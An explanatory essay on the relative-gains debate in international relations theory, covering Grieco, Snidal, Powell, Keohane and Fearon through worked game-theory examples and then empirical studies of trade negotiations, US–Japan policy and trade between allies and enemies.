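# Relative-Gains Concerns and Cooperation Against Shared Catastrophic Threats

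## What is a relative gain, and why might a state care about one?

In international relations, the relative-gains problem arises when a state refuses an agreement that would leave every party better off because a rival would gain more. Scholars debated the problem most in the 1980s and early 1990s, usually with trade and arms control in mind. It is also relevant to dangers that rival powers can reduce only by acting together.

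Suppose a trade agreement would leave state A 2 units better off than it would be without the agreement, and state B 4 units better off. Both would make an absolute gain, which is what a state gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement. A relative gain is what a state gets from an agreement compared with what a rival gets, so B would make a relative gain of 2 units. A's government would sign if it considered only A's gain, but it may hesitate if it also considers B's, even though A would be richer and nobody has cheated it.

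Two states' gains can be compared by subtraction or by division, and the two methods can give opposite answers. If state A starts with 10 units and state B with 40, and an agreement raises them to 12 and 44, B's lead grows from 30 to 32, but A rises from 25 per cent of B's size to about 27 per cent. The best-known formal statement of the concern uses subtraction, which is the usual convention, but a small state catching up with a large one could reasonably care more about the ratio.

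Some governments may care about relative gains simply because they value rank. The more serious reason is security, since states have no government over them.

### Anarchy and the question "who will gain more?"

Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises. The word does not mean chaos, since states under anarchy can still cooperate. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists arms control and tariff truces as well as arms races and trade wars. A citizen whose business partner robs her can go to court, but a state robbed by its partner has only its own strength and any allies willing to help. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who did most to build a theory on this fact, thought that even nuclear weapons had not changed it. Waltz wrote after the Cold War that they had changed how some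 states provide for their security, but that international politics was still a matter of self-help.

Waltz set out neorealism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Its core claim is that anarchy makes states put security first and watch their position relative to others. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, another realist, reduces Waltz's premises to two: states are the key actors and have no higher authority above them, and their primary motive is to survive. On his reading, these premises imply that a state will want to be somewhat more powerful than its potential rivals, because that improves its chances of survival but does not guarantee it.

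In the same book, Waltz argued that when states that feel insecure consider cooperating, they have to ask who will gain more as well as whether both sides will gain. He gave the example of a gain divided two to one, as in the trade agreement above. The state with the larger share, he argued, may use the surplus to pursue a policy meant to damage or destroy its partner.

Waltz's argument is that extra wealth or know-how can become military strength. B may be friendly today, but A cannot know who will govern B in fifteen years or what they will want. If B does turn on A, nobody is obliged to help A. So A has to count the gap in gains against the agreement now, while it can still refuse. Uncertainty about B's later intentions is enough for this argument, even if B is not hostile and A does not think it is.

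Each step can fail, because some gains are useless for coercion and some states do not feel insecure about each other. Few people would expect Belgium to turn down a customs arrangement because the Netherlands would profit slightly more from it. Waltz's sentence is about states that feel insecure, and much of the later debate is about how many pairs of states fit that description.

The argument does not require greed either. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, treated power as an end in itself and thought a rational statesman would always seek more of it. Waltz later distinguished neorealism from this view by treating power as a possibly useful means. He argued that a state runs risks with too little power, which may invite an attack, and also with too much, which may frighten other states into arming and allying against it. On Waltz's account, A hesitates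 over the trade agreement more out of concern for its security than out of desire for B's share.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Waltz's critics also started from an anarchic world, but they focused on the problem of cheating, the risk that a partner takes the benefits of an agreement and breaks its side of it. According to Oye, states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises because they cannot cede ultimate control of their conduct to a higher authority.

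The standard model of it is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, both mathematicians, devised it in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. In the version in Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), both get thirty days if neither confesses and a year if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets five years. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

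For states, staying silent corresponds to keeping an agreement, such as a limit on missiles, and confessing corresponds to secretly breaking it. Theorists most often use the payoffs below. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its word, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. Cheating is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Neither side is acting out of malice or concern for the other's score, and A would make the same choice if it couldn't see B's payoffs.

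### Why repetition helps

Governments usually deal with each other repeatedly, which changes their incentives to cooperate. Political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists* (1981) treats cooperation without a central authority as a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same pairs play many times. Axelrod and Robert Keohane, author of *After Hegemony* (1984), applied the idea to world politics in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985).

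Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for a government that is impatient or that doubts there will be a next round. Suppose each side keeps the agreement until the other cheats, and after that never cooperates again. A state that stays honest earns 3 in every round:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

A state that cheats earns 5 once and then 1 for ever:

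5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Cooperating yields at least as much as cheating when *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the drop from the cheater's payoff to the punishment payoff that follows. Two complete egoists who value the next round at least half as much as the current one can therefore sustain cooperation without a higher authority to enforce it.

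The figure of 0.5 assumes the harshest possible punishment. Axelrod's favourite strategy, "tit for tat", is milder. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and so forgives a cheat who returns to honesty. A state facing that strategy could alternate between cheating and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, steady honesty matches or beats alternating only if the weight is at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or two thirds.

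Repetition does not always sustain cooperation. If both sides know which round is the last, they have no reason to be honest in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Eric Rasmusen calls this the Chainstore Paradox in his textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, and he does not think that discounting, uncertain end dates or even infinite repetition solves it satisfactorily. Infinite repetition makes cooperation possible, but also many other outcomes, including permanent cheating. Keohane argues in a footnote that ordinary players do not reason backwards from a distant last round, which seems fair for trade ministers who expect their successors to be meeting for decades.

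### What institutions add

The calculation above assumed that A notices cheating at once. If B can cheat for several rounds before A finds out, B collects 5 in each of those rounds. The minimum weight B must place on the future to stay honest then rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 if detection takes two rounds, and to about 0.84 if it takes four. Two governments might therefore sustain an agreement only with good inspection.

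Neoliberal institutionalism is the theory that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy when institutions make cheating visible and harmful to the cheater. Keohane's *After Hegemony* is its founding text. Keohane adopted the realists' picture of states as rational egoists to show that realist pessimism about cooperation did not follow from it. He used "regimes" to mean the principles, rules and procedures that governments come to expect of each other in some field, such as the trade rules under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

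Keohane draws a comparison with the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer low prices for all cars, owners of good cars keep them, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. A dealer with a reputation to lose can fix this. Regimes do something similar for governments. They set standards for judging a partner's record, and their secretariats supply information to all members more or less equally. They also tie issues together, so a discriminatory tariff becomes a violation of GATT, with consequences in other negotiations, rather than an isolated dispute. Keohane concedes that regimes cannot police their members, who have to impose any penalties themselves, and that such enforcement is "neither swift nor certain".

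A state that hides how it makes decisions may think it is protecting itself, but its partners cannot tell how firmly it stands behind an agreement, so they will trust its promises less.

Keohane points to a good deal of compliance with international rules, and quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin as saying that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. This is decent evidence against the view that promises between states are worthless, but weak evidence about relative gains, because a government that dislikes how an agreement divides the benefits can decline to sign it, and declining is not a breach. Keohane also limited his forecast of substantial cooperation to the advanced market economies. In 1984 most of those were allies of the United States, which made them the states least likely to fear what a partner would do with a larger share.

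A deeper gap comes from Keohane's assumption that governments are egoists, which judge outcomes only by their own welfare. In a passage on status, he grants that governments may "resist even mutually beneficial cooperation if it helps others more than themselves". But he sets the point aside to explain why discord arises even without such motives. Joseph Grieco's critique, which made relative gains a central dispute in the field, focused on this omission.

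### Cheating, free-riding and relative gains

People often run three obstacles together here, partly because all of them can end in the same failed negotiation.

Cheating means breaking a promise. In the earlier trade agreement, worth 2 to A and 4 to B, A might hold back because it suspects that B will secretly keep its tariffs. A then fears getting less than 2, and reliable inspection would relieve that fear.

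States can free-ride without having promised anything, when nobody can keep non-contributors from enjoying the result. Suppose ten states can each contribute 1 unit to a common project, and every unit contributed yields 0.3 to each of the ten. If all contribute, each receives 3 for its 1 unit. But a state that withholds its unit saves 1 and loses only 0.3, so each waits for the others. Keohane, following the economist Mancur Olson, notes that small groups avoid this problem more easily because their members can watch and respond to one another. It also helps when a group can reserve benefits for contributors, as the International Energy Agency does by entitling only its members to its emergency oil-sharing.

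Neither remedy removes a concern with relative gains. Even if inspection is perfect, there are no outsiders, and B honours every clause, A still gets 2 and B still gets 4. Better monitoring may increase the concern by making A certain of how far it will fall behind. The concern would ease with a different division, a payment from B to A, or some assurance that B cannot turn its extra 2 into power over A.

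The Prisoner's Dilemma makes it easy to confuse fear of cheating with concern about relative gains, because a state that keeps its word while the other cheats gets nothing and also ends up 5 units behind. A realist can focus on the gap, and an institutionalist can focus on the cheating. Asking whether state A would still object if both states kept the agreement separates the two concerns.

### Shared catastrophic threats

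A shared catastrophic threat is a danger that would severely harm all the states concerned, regardless of its cause. Examples include a large asteroid and a lethal virus that crosses borders. The definition excludes a surprise attack that devastates only its target and a mild recession that hurts every state but devastates none. Dangers that would devastate some states and merely inconvenience others are borderline cases.

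On the face of it, rivals should find cooperation easiest against a shared catastrophic threat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A and B would each lose 100 units in a disaster, and that they can prevent it together if A contributes 4 units and B contributes 2. A then gains 96 and B gains 98. The gap is 2, as in the trade agreement, but it is now about a fiftieth of A's gain instead of all of it.

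The incentive to cheat may shrink as well. If one state's breach is enough to bring on the disaster, the cheat suffers too, and the game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Free-riding is harder to prevent, because a state that did nothing to help deflect an asteroid still benefits when it misses. But Olson allowed for the case in which one member of a group gains so much from a good that it will provide it alone, and such a member is most likely to exist when the good is the prevention of a catastrophe.

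Neorealism's own premises support the same conclusion. If states want survival most, and relative position matters because it helps them survive, then a threat to survival should come first. Waltz did not accept that inference. He denied that a shared interest in solving global problems is enough to produce global solutions. His doubt has some force even in the invented case, because the 100 units are the same for both states but the 4 and the 2 are not. If A's 4 consists of missiles or a leading industry, the gap may matter to A far more than its size suggests.

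## How can a state refuse a deal that would leave it better off?

Waltz explained why a state might fear a partner's larger share, but not how much of its own gain it would give up to prevent that. Joseph Grieco proposed a formula for this in 1988. In 1991 the political scientists Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell published separate models, and both concluded that the fear should stop cooperation less often than Grieco thought.

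### Grieco's sensitivity to gaps

Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) argues that Keohane, Axelrod and other institutionalists had reduced anarchy to the problem of cheating and left out the danger from a partner that grows stronger. Grieco also objected that the states in their models care only about absolute gains. Arthur Stein, one of the institutionalists, had already called this assumption "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest".

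Grieco gave the state a utility, a number by which it ranks outcomes, that also depends on its partner's payoff:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is the state's own payoff and *W* is its partner's. The coefficient *k* is the state's sensitivity to gaps, or how much its satisfaction, *U*, falls for each unit by which its partner gains more than it does. If having no agreement is worth zero, the state should sign when *U* is above zero.

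In the trade agreement from the last section, A gets 2 and B gets 4, so A's utility *U* is 2 − 2*k*. A signs if *k* is 0.5, which makes *U* 1, but refuses if *k* is 2, which makes *U* −2. A refuses whenever *k* is greater than its own gain divided by the gap between the two gains, which here is 1.

Grieco expected *k* to vary between relationships. It is higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards an old ally, higher when an agreement concerns security than when it concerns prosperity, and higher for a state whose power has been declining than for one on the rise. It also depends on whether a payoff strengthens a state in the field where it earns it, and on convertibility, or how easily the state can turn that strength into military or coercive power over the other side. He thought *k* stayed above zero even between allies, since no state can be sure that a friend will remain one.

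The formula fits awkwardly with Grieco's description of states as "defensive positionalists", which want to stop others from gaining on them more than they want to get ahead, because it also rewards a state for gaining more than its partner. B's utility from the trade agreement is 4 + 2*k*, so the more anxious B is about its position, the more it likes the deal. A purely defensive state would count only unfavourable gaps. Counting only those gaps wouldn't change A's decision, because A is the state that falls behind.

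In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) noticed a larger inconsistency. Grieco also wrote that a state will decline an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large. Lieshout applied Grieco's formula to a state that expects 25 units while its partner gets 60. The verbal rule says the state should refuse, but if *k* is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. Lieshout concluded that the coefficient, which was meant to make cooperation look harder, makes it easier than the verbal rule does. His arithmetic is right, but I think the fault lies in the rule, because hardly any agreement benefits both sides equally and a state that followed it would sign very few.

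Lieshout also objected that Grieco compared a state's payoff with its partner's but neglected how the state would fare without the agreement. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it does, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The formula can account for this if *V* is the gain over having no agreement, because *V* is then very large.

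### Snidal's trust dilemma

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) examines what happens to the standard games of cooperation when states care about relative gains. In its model, a state's utility is its own payoff minus *r* times the other state's, so the state cares only about its own payoff when *r* is 0 and only about the difference between the two payoffs when *r* is 1.

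Snidal's measure and Grieco's rank deals in the same order. Grieco's formula expands to (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW*. Dividing by 1 + *k* doesn't change the ranking and gives *V* − [*k*/(1 + *k*)]*W*, which is Snidal's measure with *r* equal to *k*/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 1, *r* is one half, and *r* reaches 1 only if *k* is infinite.

In an illustrative trust dilemma, each state gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. The table shows A's utility at four levels of *r*.

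| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1/3 | *r* = 1/2 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 2.67 | 2 | 0 |
| Only A defects | 3 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A cooperates | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

Once *r* passes one third, A does better by defecting even when it is sure that B will cooperate. It already did better by defecting if B defected, so the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the payoffs themselves have not changed. When *r* reaches 1, the game is zero-sum, so whatever A gains, B loses, and mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection.

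If both states cooperate here, each gets 4 and there is no gap. A defects because it would finish 2 units ahead if it defected alone, and because it fears finishing 2 units behind if the other state did. Concern about relative gains has made the cheating problem worse, so better inspection would help here, unlike in the trade agreement.

Snidal concluded that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the original game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section, if *r* is one half, the weight that two states must put on the next round to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. In the trust dilemma, the same *r* requires a weight of only 0.33. When *r* is 1, states can't sustain cooperation in either game, however patient they are.

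### What happens with more than two states

Snidal's best-known result is that relative-gains concerns inhibit cooperation less as the number of states grows. When A makes a deal with B, B's gain weakens A's position relative to B alone, while A's own gain improves its position relative to every other state. If A refuses and other states keep cooperating, A falls behind them.

Suppose A divides its concern for relative gains, *r*, equally among all the other states. With three states, the trust dilemma becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* exceeds two thirds. With four or more, it never does, because *r* cannot exceed 1. Having more states also makes cooperation easier in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states that care only about relative gains cannot cooperate at all, but three can if they give the next round a weight of 0.78, and eleven can with a weight of 0.56. That is close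 to the 0.5 needed when no state cares about relative gains.

The result in that example depends heavily on concern being spread evenly. A government with ten neighbours may fear only one of them. If A puts 90 per cent of its concern on B, its trust dilemma with B becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* passes 0.37, almost as early as in a world of two states. So how concentrated a state's fears are matters more than how many other states there are. Snidal allowed for something like this when he wrote that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central actors.

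Grieco rejected the result in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, arguing that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof, intended to show that the effect weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco objected to.

Mosher (2003) argued that Snidal's result depends on two wrong assumptions. The first is that states compare gains in absolute units, when they actually compare percentages. The second is that additional states come from outside the system, when at present the number rises because existing states break up.

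Having more rivals can make a state less reluctant to cooperate, because each rival's gain matters less to it. This effect can disappear if the state compares percentage gains and the extra rival comes from the break-up of an existing one. Suppose A and B each have 100 units and can make a deal worth 4 to each, so that both grow by 4 per cent. B then splits into two states of 50, and A can make the same deal with one of them. The partner still gains 4 units, but it now grows by 8 per cent. Its gain counts half as much in A's concern because it is one of two rivals, but the gain is twice as large in percentage terms, so A is exactly as reluctant as before.

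Mosher found that relative-gains concerns can, under many conditions, keep inhibiting cooperation as the number of states rises. He used this to make predictions about the break-up of states, such as the Soviet Union, and about mergers, such as the European Union. His objection is strongest when new states are fragments of an old one, and weaker when a state gains a serious rival because an existing distant power has become able to reach it. Whether governments think in percentages or in units is a question of fact that modeling cannot settle.

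### Powell's game, in which nobody wants to be ahead

Grieco and Snidal both assume that states' preferences include a concern with relative gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to that assumption. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, and their concern with relative gains comes from the constraints they face, above all the cost of using force. The simplified game below uses the same mechanism with invented numbers.

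States A and B each start with 10 units, and each wants to end with as many units as possible. A moves first and either signs the trade agreement, which gives A 2 units and B 4, or refuses it. B then decides whether to attack. An attacker wins only if it is at least 2 units ahead, and the winner takes all the loser's units. The war costs the attacker *c*.

If A refuses, both have 10 and B cannot win, so A ends with 10. If A signs, A has 12 and B has 14. B can then stay at peace and keep 14, or attack and end with 26 − *c*, so it attacks if *c* is below 12.

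Suppose the war would cost B 5. If A signed the agreement, B would attack and end with 21, and A would end with nothing. A can work this out beforehand, so it refuses and keeps its 10. If the war would cost B 15, B would end with only 11 by attacking, so it stays at peace. A signs and ends with 12.

A has the same preferences in both cases, and they don't include B's wealth. An observer who saw only A's choices might conclude that A had a high *k* in the first case and a low one in the second. Powell made roughly this point about Grieco's formula in *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), a review of the debate. In his view, the formula might serve as a "reduced form", a shorthand for the results of some fuller model, but Grieco seemed to treat it as true of states in general.

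B can use the gap to hurt A without fighting. If a war would cost 5 units, attacking would make B 7 units richer, so B could demand at least 7 from A in exchange for not attacking. That would leave A with at most 5, half of what it had before the agreement, so the threat of war is enough to make A refuse the deal.

The less convertible the gains are into military power, the larger the lead B needs to win. If B had to be 3 units ahead, its lead of 2 would be useless, and A would sign even when war would do little damage. Good defences could have the same effect, as could an agreement whose benefits have no military use.

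The same mechanism can prevent cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both states value each round at 0.8 of the one before. Cooperation is then worth 15 to each, while cheating once and being punished in every later round is worth 9, so they cooperate. But suppose a state that has cheated successfully, and is 5 units ahead, can conquer its victim, losing *c* units once and gaining 6 in every later round. Cheating followed by conquest is worth 29 − 0.8*c*, which is more than cooperation whenever *c* is below 17.5. The threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating because a conquered state cannot retaliate. Miller (2025) argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

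Powell could therefore treat many of the differences between neorealism and neoliberal institutionalism as special cases of one model. His states behave as neorealists expect when the losses from using force are small enough to make it worthwhile, and as institutionalists expect when the losses are too large. Miller compares this with how economists study firms. Economists do not explain the difference between a monopolist's prices and a competitive firm's by saying that only one of them wants profit.

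In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Status and a general unease about depending on a stronger partner, even without a military threat, are obvious candidates. Powell replied by discussing the value of working with alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. His approach has a practical advantage here because a government worried about a rival's gain can sometimes change how much the rival would lose by going to war, whereas a preference for being ahead gives it nothing to change.

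### Keohane's reply

Keohane answered Grieco in a 1993 chapter, *Institutionalist Theory and the Realist Challenge After the Cold War*. He accepted that states may care about relative gains, but argued that they should do so mainly when present gains can change the later balance of power and there is a real chance that a partner will use its added power against them. He also conceded that his earlier work had paid too little attention to how states divide the benefits of cooperation.

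This is close to Powell's position, and it narrows the dispute with Grieco considerably. Grieco believed the conditions hold to some extent in every relationship, while Keohane believed they often do not hold at all, for instance among the advanced market economies. Both can accept Powell's game and still disagree about how many pairs of states are in the version where war would do them little damage.

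### Stalling over which deal to choose

If A and B could divide the 6 units from their trade agreement evenly, there would be no gap, and Grieco's formula would give each state a utility of 3 whatever its *k*. Both would then prefer the agreement to nothing. In the war game, an even split would leave both with 13 and neither able to attack. B should be willing to offer this split, because otherwise it gets no agreement. This complicates Grieco's argument. A concern with relative gains should lead states to argue about shares and compensation, and should prevent an agreement only when they cannot adjust the shares, as may happen when the benefit is a military secret or a lead in some industry.

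But states argue about shares even when they do not care about relative gains. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, observed that there are almost always many ways to write a treaty, and that the parties may disagree about which is best even when several would be better for everyone than no treaty. Following John Nash and Thomas Schelling, he called this a bargaining problem. He thought that in virtually every attempt at cooperation, whether on arms, trade or the environment, the parties have to solve a bargaining problem before they reach the question of enforcement, which the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma describes.

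James Fearon modelled bargaining and enforcement as consecutive phases of one game. States first hold out for the version of a deal they prefer until one gives way, and then they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to enforce the result. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep their promises, as Axelrod and Keohane had argued. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer.

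Suppose A and B must choose between two versions of an agreement that would last indefinitely. One gives A 2 units a year and B 4, and the other gives A 4 and B 2. Until they settle, both get nothing. If A values each year's benefits at 0.6 of the previous year's, accepting B's preferred version now is worth 5 units to A. Getting its own version is worth 6 after a one-year delay but only 3.6 after two, so A would wait at most a year. If A instead values each year's benefits at 0.9 of the previous year's, accepting B's version now is worth 20, and getting its own is still worth more than that after six years of deadlock. B can make the same calculation. Two patient governments may therefore go years without an agreement, even if they could easily enforce either version.

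Fearon suggested that this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory of cooperation does. It is also a serious rival to Grieco's explanation of failed negotiations, because A would complain that B is getting too much under either account. Grieco's explanation is that A fears what B will do with the surplus, while Fearon's is that A thinks it can get a better offer. Once convinced that 2 and 4 was B's final offer, A would sign if it had only been bargaining, but not if its *k* were above 1. Governments rarely reveal which motive they have. Fearon notes that negotiators usually do not know each other's true minimum and have room to bluff, and a minister who wants better terms has good reason to sound alarmed about national security.

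Harrison Wagner, another theorist of bargaining, went further and argued, as Miller reports it, that every gain is relative, because any good worth fighting over is divisible and a larger share for one side is a smaller share for the other. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India about their disputed border. It reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after 1962, so India got less than it wanted. Miller counts the goodwill that followed as a dividend, separate from the division. The argument is sound when states choose between two versions of an agreement, where one state can gain only at the other's expense, but not when they choose between an agreement and none, where both can gain. It also uses "relative" for the difference between what a state got and what it might have got, whereas Grieco was comparing a state with its rival.

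### The cost of deterring a richer rival

In Powell's game, A loses because B attacks or threatens to. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models a loss that states can suffer even at peace. Each state is unsure how much of its territory the other wants, so both arm to deter each other. Arming uses up resources, which makes the status quo less valuable to the state that arms and so makes that state harder to deter.

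Suppose state A has an income of 10 and expects to end up with 7 if it goes to war. If it spends nothing on arms, it prefers peace. If it has to spend 4 on arms, peace is worth only 6 to it, and it prefers war. B then has to arm more heavily to deter A, which makes peace worth less to B and gives A more reason to fear B. Each state's precautions make peace worse for the other and lead it to arm further, even if neither wanted war at the beginning.

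By the same reasoning, A could have grounds to refuse the trade agreement even if it was confident that it could deter B, because B's larger gain could fund an arms buildup that A would have to match. If B spent part of its 4 units on weapons and A had to spend 3 more to keep up, A's gain of 2 would become a loss of 1.

### What the debate settled

By 1993 few participants in the debate still claimed that states pursue only absolute gains or only relative gains. Powell and Snidal both presented their models as contributions to a theory that would draw on both realism and neoliberalism. Realists were still right, against the institutionalists of the 1980s, that a state can have good reason to refuse an agreement that makes it richer, even if both sides would keep it. Their claim that anarchy by itself produces this result held up less well, because anarchy is the same for every pair of states,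 while in Powell's model a state's decision to sign depends on the cost of force and on how large a lead an attacker needs.

The models do not show how often those conditions hold. Miller complains that much of the original debate was about which preferences to assume, and that no evidence can decide between assumptions. Grieco later tested his view against trade negotiations between the United States and Europe, but his key quantity, the sensitivity coefficient *k*, remained vague. Halás, in *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*, points out that nobody in the original debate had formalised it and proposes a way to do so. Powell's version replaces *k* with quantities that are easier to define, but a government deciding whether to sign has to estimate what its rival would lose by going to war many years later, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

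## Do governments and citizens in fact weigh what a rival gains?

Governments often turn down profitable agreements, but the refusal alone doesn't show why. Suppose the United States rejects a tariff deal with Japan that would enrich both countries, but Japan more. The president may fear a stronger Japan. He may also doubt that Japanese officials will apply the deal honestly, or want the votes of steelworkers who would lose their jobs while millions of shoppers gained a few dollars each. He may think it unfair that Japan is giving up less, or he may be holding out for better terms, as in Fearon's bargaining model. Speeches don't settle the question, because an industry that wants protection will call its products vital to defence whether or not they are.

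Researchers have tried to separate these motives by tracing how officials argued over particular deals, comparing trade between allies with trade between enemies, and asking members of the public about hypothetical deals. The survey experiments control the motives best, but their results may not apply to governments.

### The Tokyo Round codes

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his argument on the Tokyo Round, a set of GATT negotiations that ended in 1979. Besides cutting tariffs, the negotiators wrote codes on non-tariff barriers, such as technical standards, subsidies and rules that reserve government contracts for domestic firms. Grieco examined how, between 1980 and 1987, the United States and the European Community complied with the codes, settled disputes under them and tried to extend them.

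This should be one of the easiest cases for institutionalist theory, because the two sides were rich and allied, dealt with each other constantly, and had the GATT to monitor compliance. If fear of cheating were the only obstacle, the codes should have worked well. Some did and some did not, and Grieco argued that this was because each party feared its partner would gain more from cooperation. On this account, the Community held back where it expected stricter rules to favour American firms, as in government purchasing.

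This is good evidence that monitoring and repeated dealings are not always enough. It is weaker evidence for relative gains, because European manufacturers that depended on state contracts would have lobbied against foreign competitors regardless of which side gained more overall. Both sides had also signed the codes, so if concern about relative gains had an effect, it slowed the writing of further rules but did not prevent the agreement. No European government expected the United States to use its export earnings to attack it, so the concern cannot have come from the threat of war, as it does in Powell's model.

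### American policy towards Japan

In a 1991 article on the American response to Japanese industrial policy, Michael Mastanduno studied a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Under Grieco's conditions, Japan's status as an ally should lower the sensitivity to gaps, *k*, but its decades of catching up with the United States should raise it. Porges, a former lawyer at the Office of the US Trade Representative, describes 1989 as the year when "revisionist" views of Japan became respectable in Washington. Revisionists held that Japan was not an ordinary market economy and that the United States should stop treating it as one.

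The United States and Japan agreed in 1988 to develop a fighter, the FS-X, from the American F-16. Critics in Washington objected that Japanese firms would learn enough from the project to compete in civil aircraft as well. In response to these objections, the new Bush administration renegotiated the terms in 1989 and obtained a guaranteed share of the production work and tighter limits on the transfer of software. The project then went ahead.

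Policy on satellites also changed. In 1989 Washington named Japan's public purchasing of satellites as an unfair practice under Super 301, a provision of American trade law that allowed it to threaten retaliation. In 1990 Japan agreed to open most of those purchases to foreign bidders. However, a government that cared only about absolute gains would also have wanted access to that market.

Some advocates of high-definition television explicitly argued for it on security grounds. Crane compared the electronics industries to a food chain, with advanced television linked to many others, and warned that choosing the wrong system could harm the economy and national security. The Bush administration still declined to fund a large programme.

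*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) quotes Mastanduno's conclusion that there were "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in the American policy process. The outcomes were less uniform. Policy changed on the fighter and the satellites, which have obvious military uses, but not on television, whose military value was indirect. This pattern fits the convertibility explanation. But helping the television industry also meant spending public money to support a chosen industry, which the administration opposed on principle, and three cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

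Japan's own conduct is harder for the theory to explain. In the same period, it guarded its position more closely in trade and investment with the United States, its military protector, and with Western Europe than it did with China, which was nearer and not an ally.

### Trade with allies and trade with enemies

In 1993, Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield looked for evidence of relative-gains concerns in trade statistics. They started from trade's security externalities, the effects on military power that trading firms have no reason to consider. A country that can import grain for less than it costs to grow can move farm workers into shipyards. The larger navy helps its trading partner if the two are allies and threatens it if they are adversaries. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected trade to be freer within alliances than across them, and tested this on 80 years of data beginning in 1905.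 According to Yeung and Quek's summary, free trade was more frequent within military alliances but not across them.

Gowa and Mansfield also expected alliances to turn into free-trade groups more readily in a world divided between two blocs. A state in such a world has few other possible allies, so its partner can be fairly sure that any strength the state gains from trade will stay on the same side.

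Later work complicated this finding. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long, 2003) attributed inconsistent results in studies of alliances and trade to the difference between defence pacts and other alliances. A promise to fight for a partner gives a state a stake in that partner's strength, whereas a promise to stay neutral does not, so studies that count both as alliances may obscure the effect on trade. Allies may also trade more for unrelated reasons, such as similar political systems or old commercial ties that made the alliance attractive. The statistics are consistent with governments deliberately limiting rivals' gains, but they do not establish that governments do so.

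Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, doubted the earlier studies and predicted that security fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He argued that a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting trade when there are several great powers and alliances shift easily. He also expected relative gains from trade to be small between the countries that threaten each other most, and argued that economic conflict can make a potential enemy more dangerous. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until the summer of 1941, partly because Roosevelt feared that an embargo would push Japan into attacking its neighbours for their oil.

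Even war interrupts trade less than one might expect. *Sleeping with the Enemy* uses an interrupted time-series analysis of seven pairs of states since 1870 to test whether the level or trend of their trade changed when war began. In most cases war had no significant effect, though trade sometimes fell temporarily. With so few pairs, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect. But if relative gains dominated policy, the warring states should have stopped trading altogether, and the analysis would have detected that.

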